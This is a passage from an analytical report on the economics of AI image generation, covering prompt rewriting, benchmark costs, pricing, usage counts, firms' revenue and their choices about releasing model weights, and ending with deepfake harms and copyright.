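| Model that rewrites the prompt | GenEval | OneIG (English) | LongText (English) | CVTG |
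|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.532 | 0.893 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.820 | 0.522 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.871 | 0.546 | 0.922 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion weights | 0.874 | 0.559 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.930 | 0.557 | 0.937 | 0.869 |

Rewriting the prompt with a language model helped unless the model was very small. GPT-5.5, the only closed model tested, was clearly better than GPT-OSS on GenEval, slightly better on LongText, about equal on OneIG and worse on CVTG. GPT-OSS, which anyone can download, therefore provided most of the benefit, and it took no extra memory because Lens already uses it to read prompts. The test may also have favored GPT-5.5, because Microsoft's team used it to improve the instructions that all the rewriters followed.

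GenEval is a weak basis for a claim about quality. Tencent's report criticises its prompts as short and formulaic, which leaves a prompt rewriter a lot to add. Training a model to score well on it is also cheap. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites a method that raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 0.95 after about 90 hours on an H100 chip, or $180 at $2 an hour. An earlier method took about 2,000 hours on slower chips. GPT Image 1 scores only 0.84, but people preferred its pictures by a wide margin to those Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made before this training, 1010 to 759 in the September ratings.

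Gains were smaller or absent in other tests. In Tongyi-MAI's results for OneIG, the open multimodal model BAGEL scored 0.361 when it drew directly and 0.324 when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped it follow prompts and answer questions that needed knowledge. But a model can still lack the skill to draw what it planned, and BAGEL's lettering score fell from 0.244 to 0.020.

Votes on finished pictures also show little effect from planning so far. Artificial Analysis rates the agentic version of Nvidia's open-weight Cosmos3 at 993 and the plain version at 986, a difference within the margin of error. Tencent used example pictures with written reasoning to train HunyuanImage 3.0 to interpret a prompt, rewrite it and then draw, all in one network. A later version, Instruct, rates 994, 50 points above the original weights but only nine above the original on Tencent's cloud service. Instruct may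 also differ from the original in other ways, so the ratings cannot isolate the value of planning.

Developers can add planning to an existing generator without retraining it. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that work together to interpret the request and manage the drawing. The system cost 40% less with a small downloadable planner of 7 billion weights than with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and scored 0.2% lower on an automatic measure of how well pictures match prompts. With GPT-4o-mini, it cost about two-thirds of a cent per picture, including the hardware, and scored 6% higher than the closed FLUX1.1 pro, which cost 4 cents. *Towards Enhanced Image Generation Via Multi-modal Chain of Thought* (2025) describes how to train one model to plan a picture, draw it, look for mistakes and correct them.

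Planning itself is therefore cheap to copy. The open attempts do not show whether OpenAI's and Google's versions work better because of stronger language models, training on language and pictures together from the start, or better data.

### Comparison with language models

Training an image generator still costs far less than training a leading language model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that one large OpenAI training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low end of each range gives a total of about $130 million, roughly 200 times the cost of Z-Image. Z-Image's training used at most $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, assuming its chips ran at peak speed throughout. Epoch AI estimates $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight language model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, and gives a speculative estimate of $6.6 \times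 10^{25}$ for GPT-5.

If the best image models need a frontier language model at their core, a rival that wants to match them may have to pay to develop both. A smaller firm can download a language model instead. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight language models were about four months behind the closed ones. Whether a downloaded model is enough depends on how much OpenAI and Google gain by training on text and pictures together, and neither has published figures that show this. The closest open test is HunyuanImage 3.0, which Tencent built on its own language model and trained on both text and pictures, but it did not match the best image models.

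Computing cost does not seem to be the main reason open-weight image models trail closed ones. They typically lag by about eight months, compared with four for open-weight language models, although a leading language model costs far more to train. The comparison is rough because the two lags come from different kinds of test. Some of the difference also comes from firms keeping their better models closed. Alibaba's closed Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, for example, rates 1088, 53 points above the best open-weight image model in September.

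## Who gets the users and the revenue

If a rival offers a cheaper image model that is nearly as good as the best one, the leader can charge only as much extra as customers will pay for the difference in quality. People also choose an image generator for the app it comes in, the look of its pictures or the tools they already use, so the firms with the most users and the most revenue are often not the ones with the highest-ranked models.

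### How much extra a leader can charge

Suppose a picture from the leading model is worth $v_L$ to a customer, a picture from the rival is worth $v_R$, and the two firms charge $p_L$ and $p_R$. The customer picks the leader only if $v_L - p_L$ is at least as large as $v_R - p_R$, which means

$$p_L \le p_R + (v_L - v_R)$$

If the rival model has downloadable weights, many companies can run it, and competition pushes its price down towards the cost of making a picture, $c_R$. If the leader's own cost is $c_L$, its profit on each picture is at most

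$$p_L - c_L \le (v_L - v_R) + (c_R - c_L)$$

When the two costs are equal, the most the leader can charge above cost is the value of the difference in quality.

Blind votes give a rough idea of that value. Suppose a customer would pay $g$ more for whichever of two pictures they prefer, and the leader's picture wins a share $s$ of comparisons. The leader's pictures are then worth more on average by

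$$v_L - v_R = s\,g - (1-s)\,g = (2s-1)\,g$$

In Arena's ranking for art prompts of 29 November 2026, the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, had a median cost of 4 cents a picture. For the open-weight side, FLUX 3 Image Klein is probably about as good as Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model in that ranking, and makes a one-megapixel picture in 4 seconds on a top gaming card. If renting such a card costs $2 an hour, the computing for one picture costs

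$$\frac{4}{3600} \times \$2 \approx 0.2 \text{ cents}$$

A business may also owe a licence fee. Black Forest Labs charged about a cent a picture for commercial use of its open-weight models in 2025, which would bring the total to about 1.2 cents.

OpenAI's model therefore costs about 2.8 cents more and should win about 76% of comparisons, so $2s - 1$ is 0.52. The extra price is worth paying only if the better picture is worth at least $2.8 / 0.52$, or about 5 cents, more to the customer than the worse one. A shop that needs 100,000 thumbnails would pay $4,000 instead of $1,200, and may not earn an extra 5 cents from each slightly nicer thumbnail. A company making one picture for an advertising campaign can ignore the 2.8 cents, and even the 21 cents that OpenAI charged for its highest setting in September.

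The same calculation applies to cheaper closed models. The last column shows how much more a customer must value the better picture for Sunburst to be worth its price.

| Alternative to Sunburst | Cost per picture | Sunburst's expected win share | Extra value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.6 Flare (OpenAI) | 2 cents | 57% | 14 cents |
| MAI-Image-2.7 (Microsoft) | 3 cents | 57% | 8 cents |
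| Muse Image (Meta) | 1 cent | 73% | 7 cents |
| Open-weight model on a rented card | 1.2 cents | 76% | 5 cents |

The open-weight model is the easiest of the four for Sunburst to beat. Closed rivals and OpenAI's own cheaper model do more to limit OpenAI's price. Muse Image scored about 30 points above Qwen-Image-2.1 for roughly the same money. OpenRouter's *Meta* (2026), which gives the same price of 1 cent, reports that Muse Image also reasons before drawing and searches the web, features that OpenAI and Google sell in their best models. Qwen-Image-2.1 is not among the nine models that Arena lists as offering the best score for their cost.

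These thresholds are approximate. Arena rounds costs to the nearest cent, which matters a lot for the cheapest models, and its voters were not spending their own money. The calculation also assumes that both models can do the job. A company that has to train a model on its own products may prefer an open-weight model to a closed one, whatever the price difference.

### Four ways of counting use

In Artificial Analysis's survey, run in the third quarter of 2025 with fal's support, 74% of respondents said they used Google's family of image models. AIGazine, an AI news site, reports that the next two shares were 64% for OpenAI and 37% for FLUX, and that the whole sample was roughly 300 developers and creators. Only 209 people answered this question. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way on Google's share, and people who fill in a survey about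 generative media probably use it more than most.

The survey counted how many respondents used each model family, so it does not support AIGazine's claim that Google had captured 74% of the market. Respondents could choose several families, so the three shares add up to 175%, and someone who tried Gemini once counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Many people were also trying out the first Nano Banana, which Google released that quarter.

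A more recent count comes from OpenRouter, which lets developers use many firms' models through one account. In the week beginning 26 October 2026, Google's models received 47.5% of the service's image requests, OpenAI's 28.3%, Meta's 8.6%, ByteDance's 3.8% and Black Forest Labs' 3.5% (OpenRouter, 2026). These shares can change quickly. Google's requests had risen 29% in a week, while Black Forest Labs' had fallen 15%.

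Google's large share is surprising, because its newest model ranked only 13th for art in Arena a month later. Google's prices don't explain its share either. Nano Banana 2, the most requested model, cost 6.7 cents per 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture at its release, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, and a typical Sunburst picture costs less. Habit may be part of the reason. The first Nano Banana, by then more than a year old, still received about 440,000 requests a week, although Google had released several better models. Developers who have built a product around one model may not want to test and adjust it for another.

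OpenRouter's figures cover a small part of the market. Google's five models in its top ten received about 4.9 million requests in a week. If those made up nearly all of Google's 47.5% share, the whole service handled roughly 10 million requests that week. OpenAI's three models in the top ten received about 2.7 million. Even at ten pictures per request, that would be less than 1% of the 4 billion pictures a week that people were making with OpenAI's tools by November.

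OpenRouter gives a similar warning about its rankings of text models, which include only traffic through its service and do not measure users or spending. The rankings leave out companies that buy directly from Google or OpenAI and anyone using ChatGPT.

fal's median of 14 models per business, which covers more than images, counts models rather than pictures, so it is compatible with a high share for one or two firms. A business could make 90% of its pictures with Nano Banana and use 13 other models for the rest. fal also names the five image models with the most requests per day on its own service: Nano Banana Pro's editing version, Reve, Seedream 4.5, Qwen Image Max and FLUX.1 dev. The last of these was by then more than a year old.

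OpenAI publishes by far the largest count. It combines ChatGPT with the API, so it includes both teenagers' joke portraits and retailers' catalogue images. OpenAI gives the figure in announcements of new models, where it has an incentive to choose an impressive measure. Without a matching count from Google, the figure cannot be used to calculate OpenAI's share of all AI pictures.

| Count | What it covers | What it measures | Main weakness |
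|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, 2025 | 209 people, some answering for their organisation | Whether they use a firm's models at all | Small sample of people interested in the field |
| OpenRouter, October 2026 | About 10 million requests a week | Each firm's share of requests | Leaves out apps and direct customers |
| fal, 2026 | Businesses' systems for all media | Number of different models | The seller benefits from a high number |
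| OpenAI, November 2026 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Pictures per week | One firm's own count |

The counts disagree mainly because they cover different groups of people. In the Artificial Analysis survey, people making pictures for themselves mostly used apps, and the ChatGPT and Google apps each reached about 70% of them. Organisations used apps (65%) and APIs (62%) almost equally, and many used both. Adobe's software and Midjourney did unusually well among organisations.

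### The use that nobody counts

People who run a model on their own computers appear in almost none of these figures. Artificial Analysis found few of them, but its sample may have missed hobbyists who would not call themselves part of an industry. OpenRouter cannot record images made on a user's own graphics card. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes a related objection to OpenRouter's data on language models, which showed a falling share for those with fewer than 15 billion weights. Developers design these models to run efficiently, the post argues, so people have less need to reach them through a paid service. The image models FLUX.1 dev, Z-Image and FLUX 3 Image Klein are all below that size.

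Download figures help estimate home use, which the counts might miss. The version of Z-Image packaged for ComfyUI had 3.17 million downloads in March 2026. If one download in thirty came from a person who made 100 pictures a week, they would make about 10.6 million a week in total, roughly as many as pass through OpenRouter. To equal OpenAI's 4 billion a week, every download would have to come from a person making more than 1,200 pictures a week. Home use is therefore probably large compared with the developer services but small compared with ChatGPT. This comparison leaves out businesses that run open-weight models on their own servers, which could be making far more pictures than hobbyists.

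In August 2023, the image company Everypixel estimated that people had made more than 15 billion AI images, about 80% of them with models, services and apps based on Stable Diffusion. People still repeat the 80% figure, but it is now out of date. It predates DALL-E 3 and ChatGPT's built-in image generation, and at November 2026's rate, people using OpenAI's tools make 15 billion images in less than four weeks. Even in 2023, the figure measured use of the model, and Stability AI received no payment for most of the Stable Diffusion images.

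### Why use and revenue differ

Among language models, shares of use and revenue can differ widely. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of the text passing through the service in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. From January to late November, paid text grew 52-fold but spending only 8.4-fold, because the average price fell by 84%. Most of the text, which OpenRouter measures in tokens, now comes from AI agents that repeatedly reread long documents, and this favours cheap models.

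Open-weight image models have not won even the volume that open-weight language models have, at least among developers who use OpenRouter. Black Forest Labs, Krea and Alibaba's Qwen, which all publish some of their weights, together received 5.7% of image requests on the service in October, and some of those requests went to their closed models. One likely reason is that the best closed image models already cost only a few cents a picture, so switching saves most customers little.

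The table lists the firms with the most informative figures. The amounts measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the firms by income from images.

| Firm | Place in Arena's art ranking, November 2026 | Latest amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st | $50 billion a year, September 2026 | Revenue from all products |
| Midjourney | Not in the top 15 | $500 million a year, 2025 | Outside estimate of revenue |
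| Magnific | Sells other firms' models | $300 million a year, November 2026 | Subscription revenue, including video |
| Black Forest Labs | Not in the top 15 | $3.25 billion, December 2025 | Value that investors put on the company |
| Stability AI | 83rd of 88 | $80 million, June 2024 | New investment |

### OpenAI and Midjourney

OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, not the $68 billion reported earlier, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported* (2026). OpenAI expected it to grow 40% by the end of 2026. None of these figures separates out image generation. At the 2 cents that a GPT-Image-2.6 Flare picture costs through the API, 4 billion pictures a week would bring in about $4.2 billion a year, or 8% of OpenAI's revenue. Actual image revenue is probably much lower, because ChatGPT's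 users pay a subscription or nothing. Image generation may also persuade people to subscribe, but no published figure shows how many subscribe for that reason.

Midjourney sells little except image and video generation, and its revenue is far larger than its ranking would suggest. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) puts that revenue at $500 million, with 131 employees and no outside investors, and reports that the company was already profitable in August 2022. Revenue grew quickly from the $200 million a year, with 40 employees, that The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6* reported, citing The Information, a technology news site.

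The $500 million figure is uncertain. Latka (2026), a database of software companies, lists it as an outside estimate from May 2025, so AI Magazine may have printed an old number. The figures Latka takes from news organisations are $200 million for January 2024 and $300 million for 2024 as a whole. Latka's own data also conflict. It lists 100,000 customers, who would bring in only $144 million a year even if they all paid $120 a month, the price of the most expensive plan.

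Midjourney's business depends on subscriptions. *Midjourney Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists four plans, from $10 a month for 3.3 hours of fast computing to $120. Subscribers to the $30 plan can make unlimited pictures at slower speed for no extra charge, so a rival that charges a cent per picture has no price advantage with them. If the average customer paid $30 a month, Midjourney would need about 1.4 million customers to bring in $500 million a year.

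The revenue also seems to have kept growing after Midjourney lost first place for quality in August 2024, if the 2025 estimate is roughly right. Its customers probably pay for a look they like and a service they know, which an average of strangers' votes doesn't measure. But no revenue figure has been published since May 2025, and Google and OpenAI have released much better models since then. *'We're at a Crazy Moment in History'* (Novak, July 2026) describes Google's Nano Banana as far ahead of Midjourney in quality. It also reports that Midjourney had bought the astrology app Co-Star and planned an image generator about astrology. According to AI Magazine, Midjourney has also hired a former Apple hardware manager to develop its own chips. Both moves could make it less dependent on having the best general image generator, though a profitable company might make them anyway.

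### Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

Millions of people used Stability AI's models, but the company could not pay for its computing and left Amazon bills unpaid in 2023. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and the company cut staff the next month. In June 2024 a group of investors that included Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, put in about $80 million and appointed Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual-effects company, as chief executive. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt as part of the rescue.

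Stability AI nearly failed while its open-weight models were still the community's usual starting point, before FLUX existed. It led in users, but they could run the models without paying, and businesses could keep the income from apps they built on them. Bad management may also have played a part, since the company was spending on audio, video and 3D models at the same time.

Black Forest Labs started from the same technology and has had much more money. movetheneedle.news reports that it began with $31 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and raised another $300 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $3.25 billion. It had 100 employees in October 2026. The money it raised is investment, not income, and the valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn later.

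Heavy use can bring in little revenue. At the list prices of Black Forest Labs' newest model, the 51 million FLUX pictures made on Envato would cost only $0.8 million to $1.5 million. Licences sold to small businesses would not pay for a research laboratory either, since at $999 a month the company would need more than 8,300 customers to earn $100 million a year. Black Forest Labs therefore probably depends on larger contracts with companies that build its models into their own products. With these contracts it can earn income without finding millions of users, but it could lose that income if a customer changes supplier or builds its own model, as Microsoft did after using OpenAI's.

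### Platforms that sell everyone's models

A firm can also earn money from image generation without owning a leading model. Magnific, a Spanish company called Freepik until April 2026, offers subscribers image and video models from many makers. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $300 million by November, up from $230 million in April, according to *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding* (Constantin, 2026). By those figures, its revenue equals Midjourney's in 2024. Its chief executive, Joaquín Cuenca, wants more than $1 billion by the end of 2027.

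Magnific keeps only part of that money. Cuenca told Constantin that the company spends hundreds of millions of dollars generating what its users ask for. If he meant each year, that is at least two-thirds of current revenue. The company makes a profit before interest, tax and similar costs, but a smaller one than its sales would lead you to expect. Users want each better model on the day it comes out, so Magnific cannot save money by staying with an old one. The makers of the best models and the companies that supply the computing therefore collect a large part of what its subscribers pay.

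Adobe has a stronger position, because designers already use Photoshop and its other programs. It offers other firms' image models alongside its own Firefly models, so customers who prefer a rival's pictures can keep using Adobe's software. The Artificial Analysis survey found Adobe's software unusually popular among organisations, although only 51 of them answered that question. Canva, which builds on FLUX, can also change the model behind its design tools without its users having to switch products.

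A platform's customers give it some power over its suppliers. Magnific's suppliers were American until 2025. It now also runs video models from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba and MiniMax, and Cuenca says its users choose them for their quality. A model maker that sells through such a platform can gain customers within a day of taking the lead in quality and lose them just as quickly, while the platform keeps their subscriptions.

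## Why firms release or withhold weights

A platform such as Magnific can sell whichever model its users currently want, but a firm that trains its own models has to decide whether to release the weights of each one. It can keep the weights private and sell images, publish the weights, or publish a weaker version and sell the better one. A firm in fifth place usually has a stronger reason to publish than the leader, mainly because it has less to lose.

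### The calculation

Releasing a model pays when

$$F + G + R + S > A + X$$

Here $F$ is the income from licences, $G$ is the value to the firm of improvements that outsiders make, $R$ is the gain in reputation and hiring, and $S$ is the extra profit on something else the firm sells, such as cloud computing or chips. The costs are $A$, the profit the firm loses on its API, and $X$, the legal and safety costs the firm bears.

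The size of $A$ depends on how far ahead the model is. If the firm sells $N$ pictures a year at price $p$, each costing $c$ to make, and release leaves it selling $N'$ pictures at a lower price $p'$, then

$$A = N(p-c) - N'(p'-c)$$

A hypothetical market leader sells 2 billion pictures a year at 4 cents each. Each picture costs 1 cent to make, so the firm's annual profit is $60 million. If it releases its weights, other companies run the same model, its price falls to 1.5 cents and half its customers leave. Its profit falls by $55 million to $5 million. A hypothetical fifth-place firm with the same cost per picture sells 400 million a year at 2 cents, because several rivals already offer something as good, and its profit is $4 million. If it releases its weights, its price also falls to 1.5 cents and half its customers leave, so its profit falls by $3 million to $1 million.

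The other amounts in the table are invented too, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Firm in first place | Firm in fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Licence income ($F$) | 20 | 5 |
| Outside improvements ($G$) | 6 | 3 |
| Reputation and hiring ($R$) | 3 | 3 |
| Extra sales of other things ($S$) | 5 | 1 |
| API profit lost ($A$) | −55 | −3 |
| Legal and safety cost ($X$) | −10 | −4 |
| Result | −31 | +5 |

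Releasing its weights brings the leader $34 million in gains, against $12 million for the fifth-place firm, and the leader does at least as well on every kind of gain. The leader still loses overall, and would need $51 million of licence income to break even. The fifth-place firm would break even without selling any licences. Its rivals have already pushed its price down, so it gives up little by letting others run the model.

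The leader also loses less by releasing a model's weights as the model ages. Closed models that set a new standard in 2023 to 2025 typically stayed ahead of downloadable models for about a year. After that, the leader's old model is worth no more than the fifth-place firm's, and the right-hand column of the table applies to it. A firm can therefore sell a model while it is ahead and publish the weights later.

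Some firms keep the weights of even their outdated models private. OpenAI planned to retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026 without releasing their weights, long after open-weight models had overtaken both. Lost sales cannot explain that choice, so OpenAI must have expected little benefit from release or worried about the legal and safety risks.

### What economists have found

The evidence comes mostly from language models, which have a longer record of releases. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major models on a common benchmark scored out of 100. Owners were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a new model for every 10 points by which it beat the best open one. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to release theirs than other for-profit firms with similar models. These findings fit the worked example, but they are correlations, and firms that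 care about secrecy may also build better models.

Habibi's theory also predicts that release suits mid-sized firms, which have many products to improve but can't do all the work themselves. A small firm with few products of its own gains little from a better public model and needs income now, so it keeps its model closed. A firm that owns most of the products that could use the model has enough staff to improve it alone. Habibi assumes that a firm either gives its model away or keeps it private for a time, but small image companies publish their weights and charge businesses to use them.

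Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, allow for that middle course. In their model, which they revised in November 2026, a developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to disclose. A customer builds a product on the developer's model and becomes better at adapting it with practice. Later a rival model arrives. Disclosure makes the first model easier to adapt, but it also gives the customer tools and know-how that work with the rival's. The developer's best plan depends on how strongly the customer's experience ties it to the first model:

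- If the tie is weak, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can.
- If the tie is moderate, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less, to make leaving harder.
- If the tie is strong, the developer charges a low fee and discloses more, because a customer that has built up experience will stay.

Image models seem to fall towards the weak end. A LoRA does not work on a different base model, but the training pictures, the captions and the skill of making LoRAs carry over. The theory therefore implies that a developer of image models should publish the weights and charge for their use, as Black Forest Labs and Ideogram do. It does not fit models released under Apache 2.0, because the developer cannot require anyone to pay for using them.

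Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its cost, using 28 months of data on models from firms such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The rest of the return came later. Outside developers who adapt a model produce data and experience that the owner can use in its next one, and a better model then draws more developers. Of the four, only Alibaba's Qwen had a clear short-term gain.

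To estimate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu had to assume how much money each adopter brings in, and they chose 2.5 in the model's units. The second step of their analysis then estimated about 0.03. The calculation became unstable when they used this lower figure, so their estimate of "less than half" is rough.

Their estimates of demand are more useful here. If $q$ is a model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, one more unit of openness changes its appeal to developers by

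$$6.453 - 14.923\,q$$

which is positive below a quality of about 0.43 and negative above it. Openness probably does not drive developers away from good models, so the straight-line formula may fit badly at the top. But the direction agrees with Habibi. People choose a weak model partly because it is open, whereas a strong one attracts them anyway.

The long-term return from releasing weights looks less certain for image models. Stability AI's community did not move to Stable Diffusion 3.5, and few makers of FLUX.1 adapters moved to FLUX.2. Outsiders learned a great deal about both firms' models, but other firms could use the work these outsiders published just as easily.

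### Black Forest Labs: a weaker model free, the best one for sale

Black Forest Labs' approach closely matches the worked example. It releases the weights of models that rivals can already match, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein, and sells better ones, such as FLUX 3.1 Image.

Free weights also help firms find paying customers. A hobbyist and an advertising agency can download the same file, but the agency pays according to how it earns money with it. Black Forest Labs' *Frontier models you can customize* lists licences by type of use. The smallest covers 10,000 pictures a month for a team's own marketing and internal work, but not client work. Software companies that put image generation into their products can buy a licence for 100,000 pictures a month. Agencies get the same number for up to three clients and pay more for each extra one. All of these licences include the right to fine-tune.

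Businesses that buy a licence are paying mainly for control over the model and their data, not for cheaper pictures. Black Forest Labs says Klein costs from 0.9 cents a picture through the API. Its 2025 licence for earlier models worked out at about a cent a picture at full use, before the customer had paid for any computing.

Black Forest Labs also earns money from other people's adapters. In April 2025, Invoke (2025), a maker of image software, announced a $30-a-seat add-on that gave its customers commercial rights to any FLUX.1 dev model in their accounts, including fine-tuned versions and LoRAs. Volunteers had made many of those files for free, and each one made a Black Forest Labs licence more useful. The company also sells permission to train other models on FLUX images, which its free licence does not grant.

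These contracts can be large. Sacra estimated the company's revenue at $96 million a year in August 2025 and reported a $140 million contract with Meta a month later, nearly half of about $300 million in total contract value. Meta has since released its own image model, Muse Image, which shows that a large customer can pay for a licence while it builds a replacement.

### Ideogram: the flagship in public, for a fee

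Ideogram went further in June 2026 and published the weights of its main model. Ideogram 4.0 ranked first among open-weight models on the voting site DesignArena, behind only closed models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. A firm in that position has a strong reason to release its weights, because it cannot charge as much as the leaders, and ranking first among open-weight models brings attention that a middling rank among closed ones would not.

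Ideogram released only a compressed version of the weights and reserves the full-precision ones for large customers, according to *A frontier image model you can customize*. Anyone can use the compressed version for research and personal projects. A business pays $300 a month under a standard licence for 10,000 to 100,000 pictures, and has to negotiate if it wants to build the model into a product for its own customers. Ideogram's API charged 3 cents for the cheapest picture, so $300 would buy 10,000 of them, and a firm that makes more than that a month may save money by running the model itself.

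Ideogram argued in its press release for releasing weights because the best open-weight models increasingly come from China, and governments, defence contractors and regulated businesses need one from elsewhere. It pointed out that Australia, the US Navy and the House of Representatives restrict Chinese AI tools. But its licensing page bans military applications, which rules out part of this market.

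By October Ideogram had a newer model, version 4.5, which Black Forest Labs listed among the closed models in its tests. If 4.5 stays closed, Ideogram will have moved to the same arrangement as Black Forest Labs, with the weights of an older model public and a better model for sale.

### Alibaba: tighter terms as the models improved

Alibaba released its 2025 models, Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. It released the next version, Qwen-Image-2.0, in February 2026 as an API and a free demo. Users assumed the weights would follow, since the first version's weights had come out about a month after launch, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides with near-perfect text accuracy*.

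They waited until September for a successor they could download, Qwen-Image-2.1. It has 7 billion weights, and commercial users need a separate licence from Qwen, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026). The French site Developpez.com notes in *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* that the model is no longer under Apache 2.0. Some news coverage still called it open source, including TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). By then Alibaba had a better model, Qwen-Image-3.0, which it had launched in July and kept closed.

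Alibaba's terms became stricter as its models got better, as we would expect from Habibi's figures. Its cloud business may be another reason. Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba earns money by running Qwen models for customers. Under Apache 2.0, any other cloud company could offer the same service and keep the income, but a research licence lets Alibaba decide which companies can. Alibaba still gains attention from researchers and hobbyists. The Qwen family had more than 150,000 published derivatives on Hugging Face by August 2026, though most were probably based on the language models.

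### Firms with something else to sell

Nvidia has the simplest case for release, because it makes its money on chips. It loses few API sales when it publishes an image model such as Cosmos3, and anyone who runs the model needs hardware. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls this "layer defense", meaning that a company with a strong position in one part of an industry pays to make another part cheap. It puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight research at $26 billion and argues that profit kept by a closed laboratory is money not spent on chips, which is only partly true because closed laboratories are also among the largest buyers of chips. Open-weight models benefit Nvidia more directly by creating extra buyers, since people who run Klein at home need their own graphics card and OpenAI's customers don't.

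Nvidia also supports other firms' releases. It has invested in Black Forest Labs and helped with the smaller versions of Klein that fit on its gaming cards. According to RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026), nineteen of Nvidia's own models use OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models because the usual software licences cover only part of what a model release contains. The Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative in August 2026 to approve OpenMDW as an open-source licence. By early September the discussion had passed 90 messages without a decision.

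Stability AI had no chips, large cloud business or popular design program that could profit from the release of its weights. It also gave away a strong position, because it published its best models when they were about as good as DALL-E 2. Sacra's *Open Weights to Enterprise Revenue* blames the lack of a clear way to turn free users into company contracts. In the calculation, $G$ and $R$ were large while $F$ and $S$ were close to zero. Under the July 2024 licence, larger businesses had to pay, but FLUX.1 appeared within a month and drew the community's attention away.

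A firm with another business may also release a model to hurt a rival. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that open models' share of use in one marketplace changes with their price and abilities relative to closed models, which suggests that each release puts pressure on closed firms' prices. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expected a few companies to dominate AI because they control things newcomers lack, such as computing power, private data and information from many users. They thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals.

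They doubted that Meta would keep releasing weights. In April 2026 Meta launched its language model Muse Spark without publishing the weights, and it has not published the weights for Muse Image either. When the supply of open models depends on one company, it can end when that company changes its strategy. Open-weight image models now come mostly from firms that are behind the leaders or that sell something else.

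### What a firm cannot take back

The owner of a closed model can change it quickly, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can fix a flaw in every copy or restore a safeguard that users have removed. In August 2024 the start-up Runway deleted the Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had helped to develop, and volunteers soon posted the same files elsewhere.

A firm can use a contract to require companies to delete its weights. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require customers to report how many pictures they make, and to delete the model and everything derived from it when the licence ends. Such terms work for a business that can be found and has a reputation to protect, but they have no effect on an anonymous user who wants to make pictures that the licence forbids.

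The best-documented harm is the deepfake, a fake picture of a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict specific people, most of them on Civitai. People downloaded them nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and spring 2025. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, and many of the listings signalled that they were for sexual pictures made without consent. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The count includes variants of both Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and making one takes only a few pictures and a home computer.

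The count covers model files, so it does not show how many people were harmed. A single file may have produced thousands of images or none. The count also leaves out the many LoRAs that people train and never share.

Most of this harm falls on the people in the pictures rather than on the firm that releases the model. In the worked example, $X$ includes only the firm's own costs, such as lawsuits, lost partners and bad publicity. A release can therefore be profitable for the firm and harmful overall. The model's rank also matters little to victims, since even the fifth-best model can make a convincing fake.

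So far, the sites that share adapters have faced more pressure than the firms that make base models. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card-payment provider over sexual AI material, and the same month it banned AI models and pictures that depict real people. In July 2025 it blocked visitors from the United Kingdom rather than comply with the Online Safety Act, a British law on harmful content. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It gave websites until May 2026 to set up a process for removing reported pictures within 48 hours.

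Payment firms had a quick effect because Civitai needed their services. Their pressure does not affect copies that people have already saved, or sites that take no card payments. Wang and colleagues' survey, which ran to May 2026, still found about 24,000 models advertised for restricted material across eight sites, although many of them do not depict real people.

### Copyright

Firms can face copyright claims whether or not they release weights, but releasing them also raises the question of whether the weights file is itself an unlawful copy of the training images. If it is, anyone who posts or hosts the file may be distributing copies.

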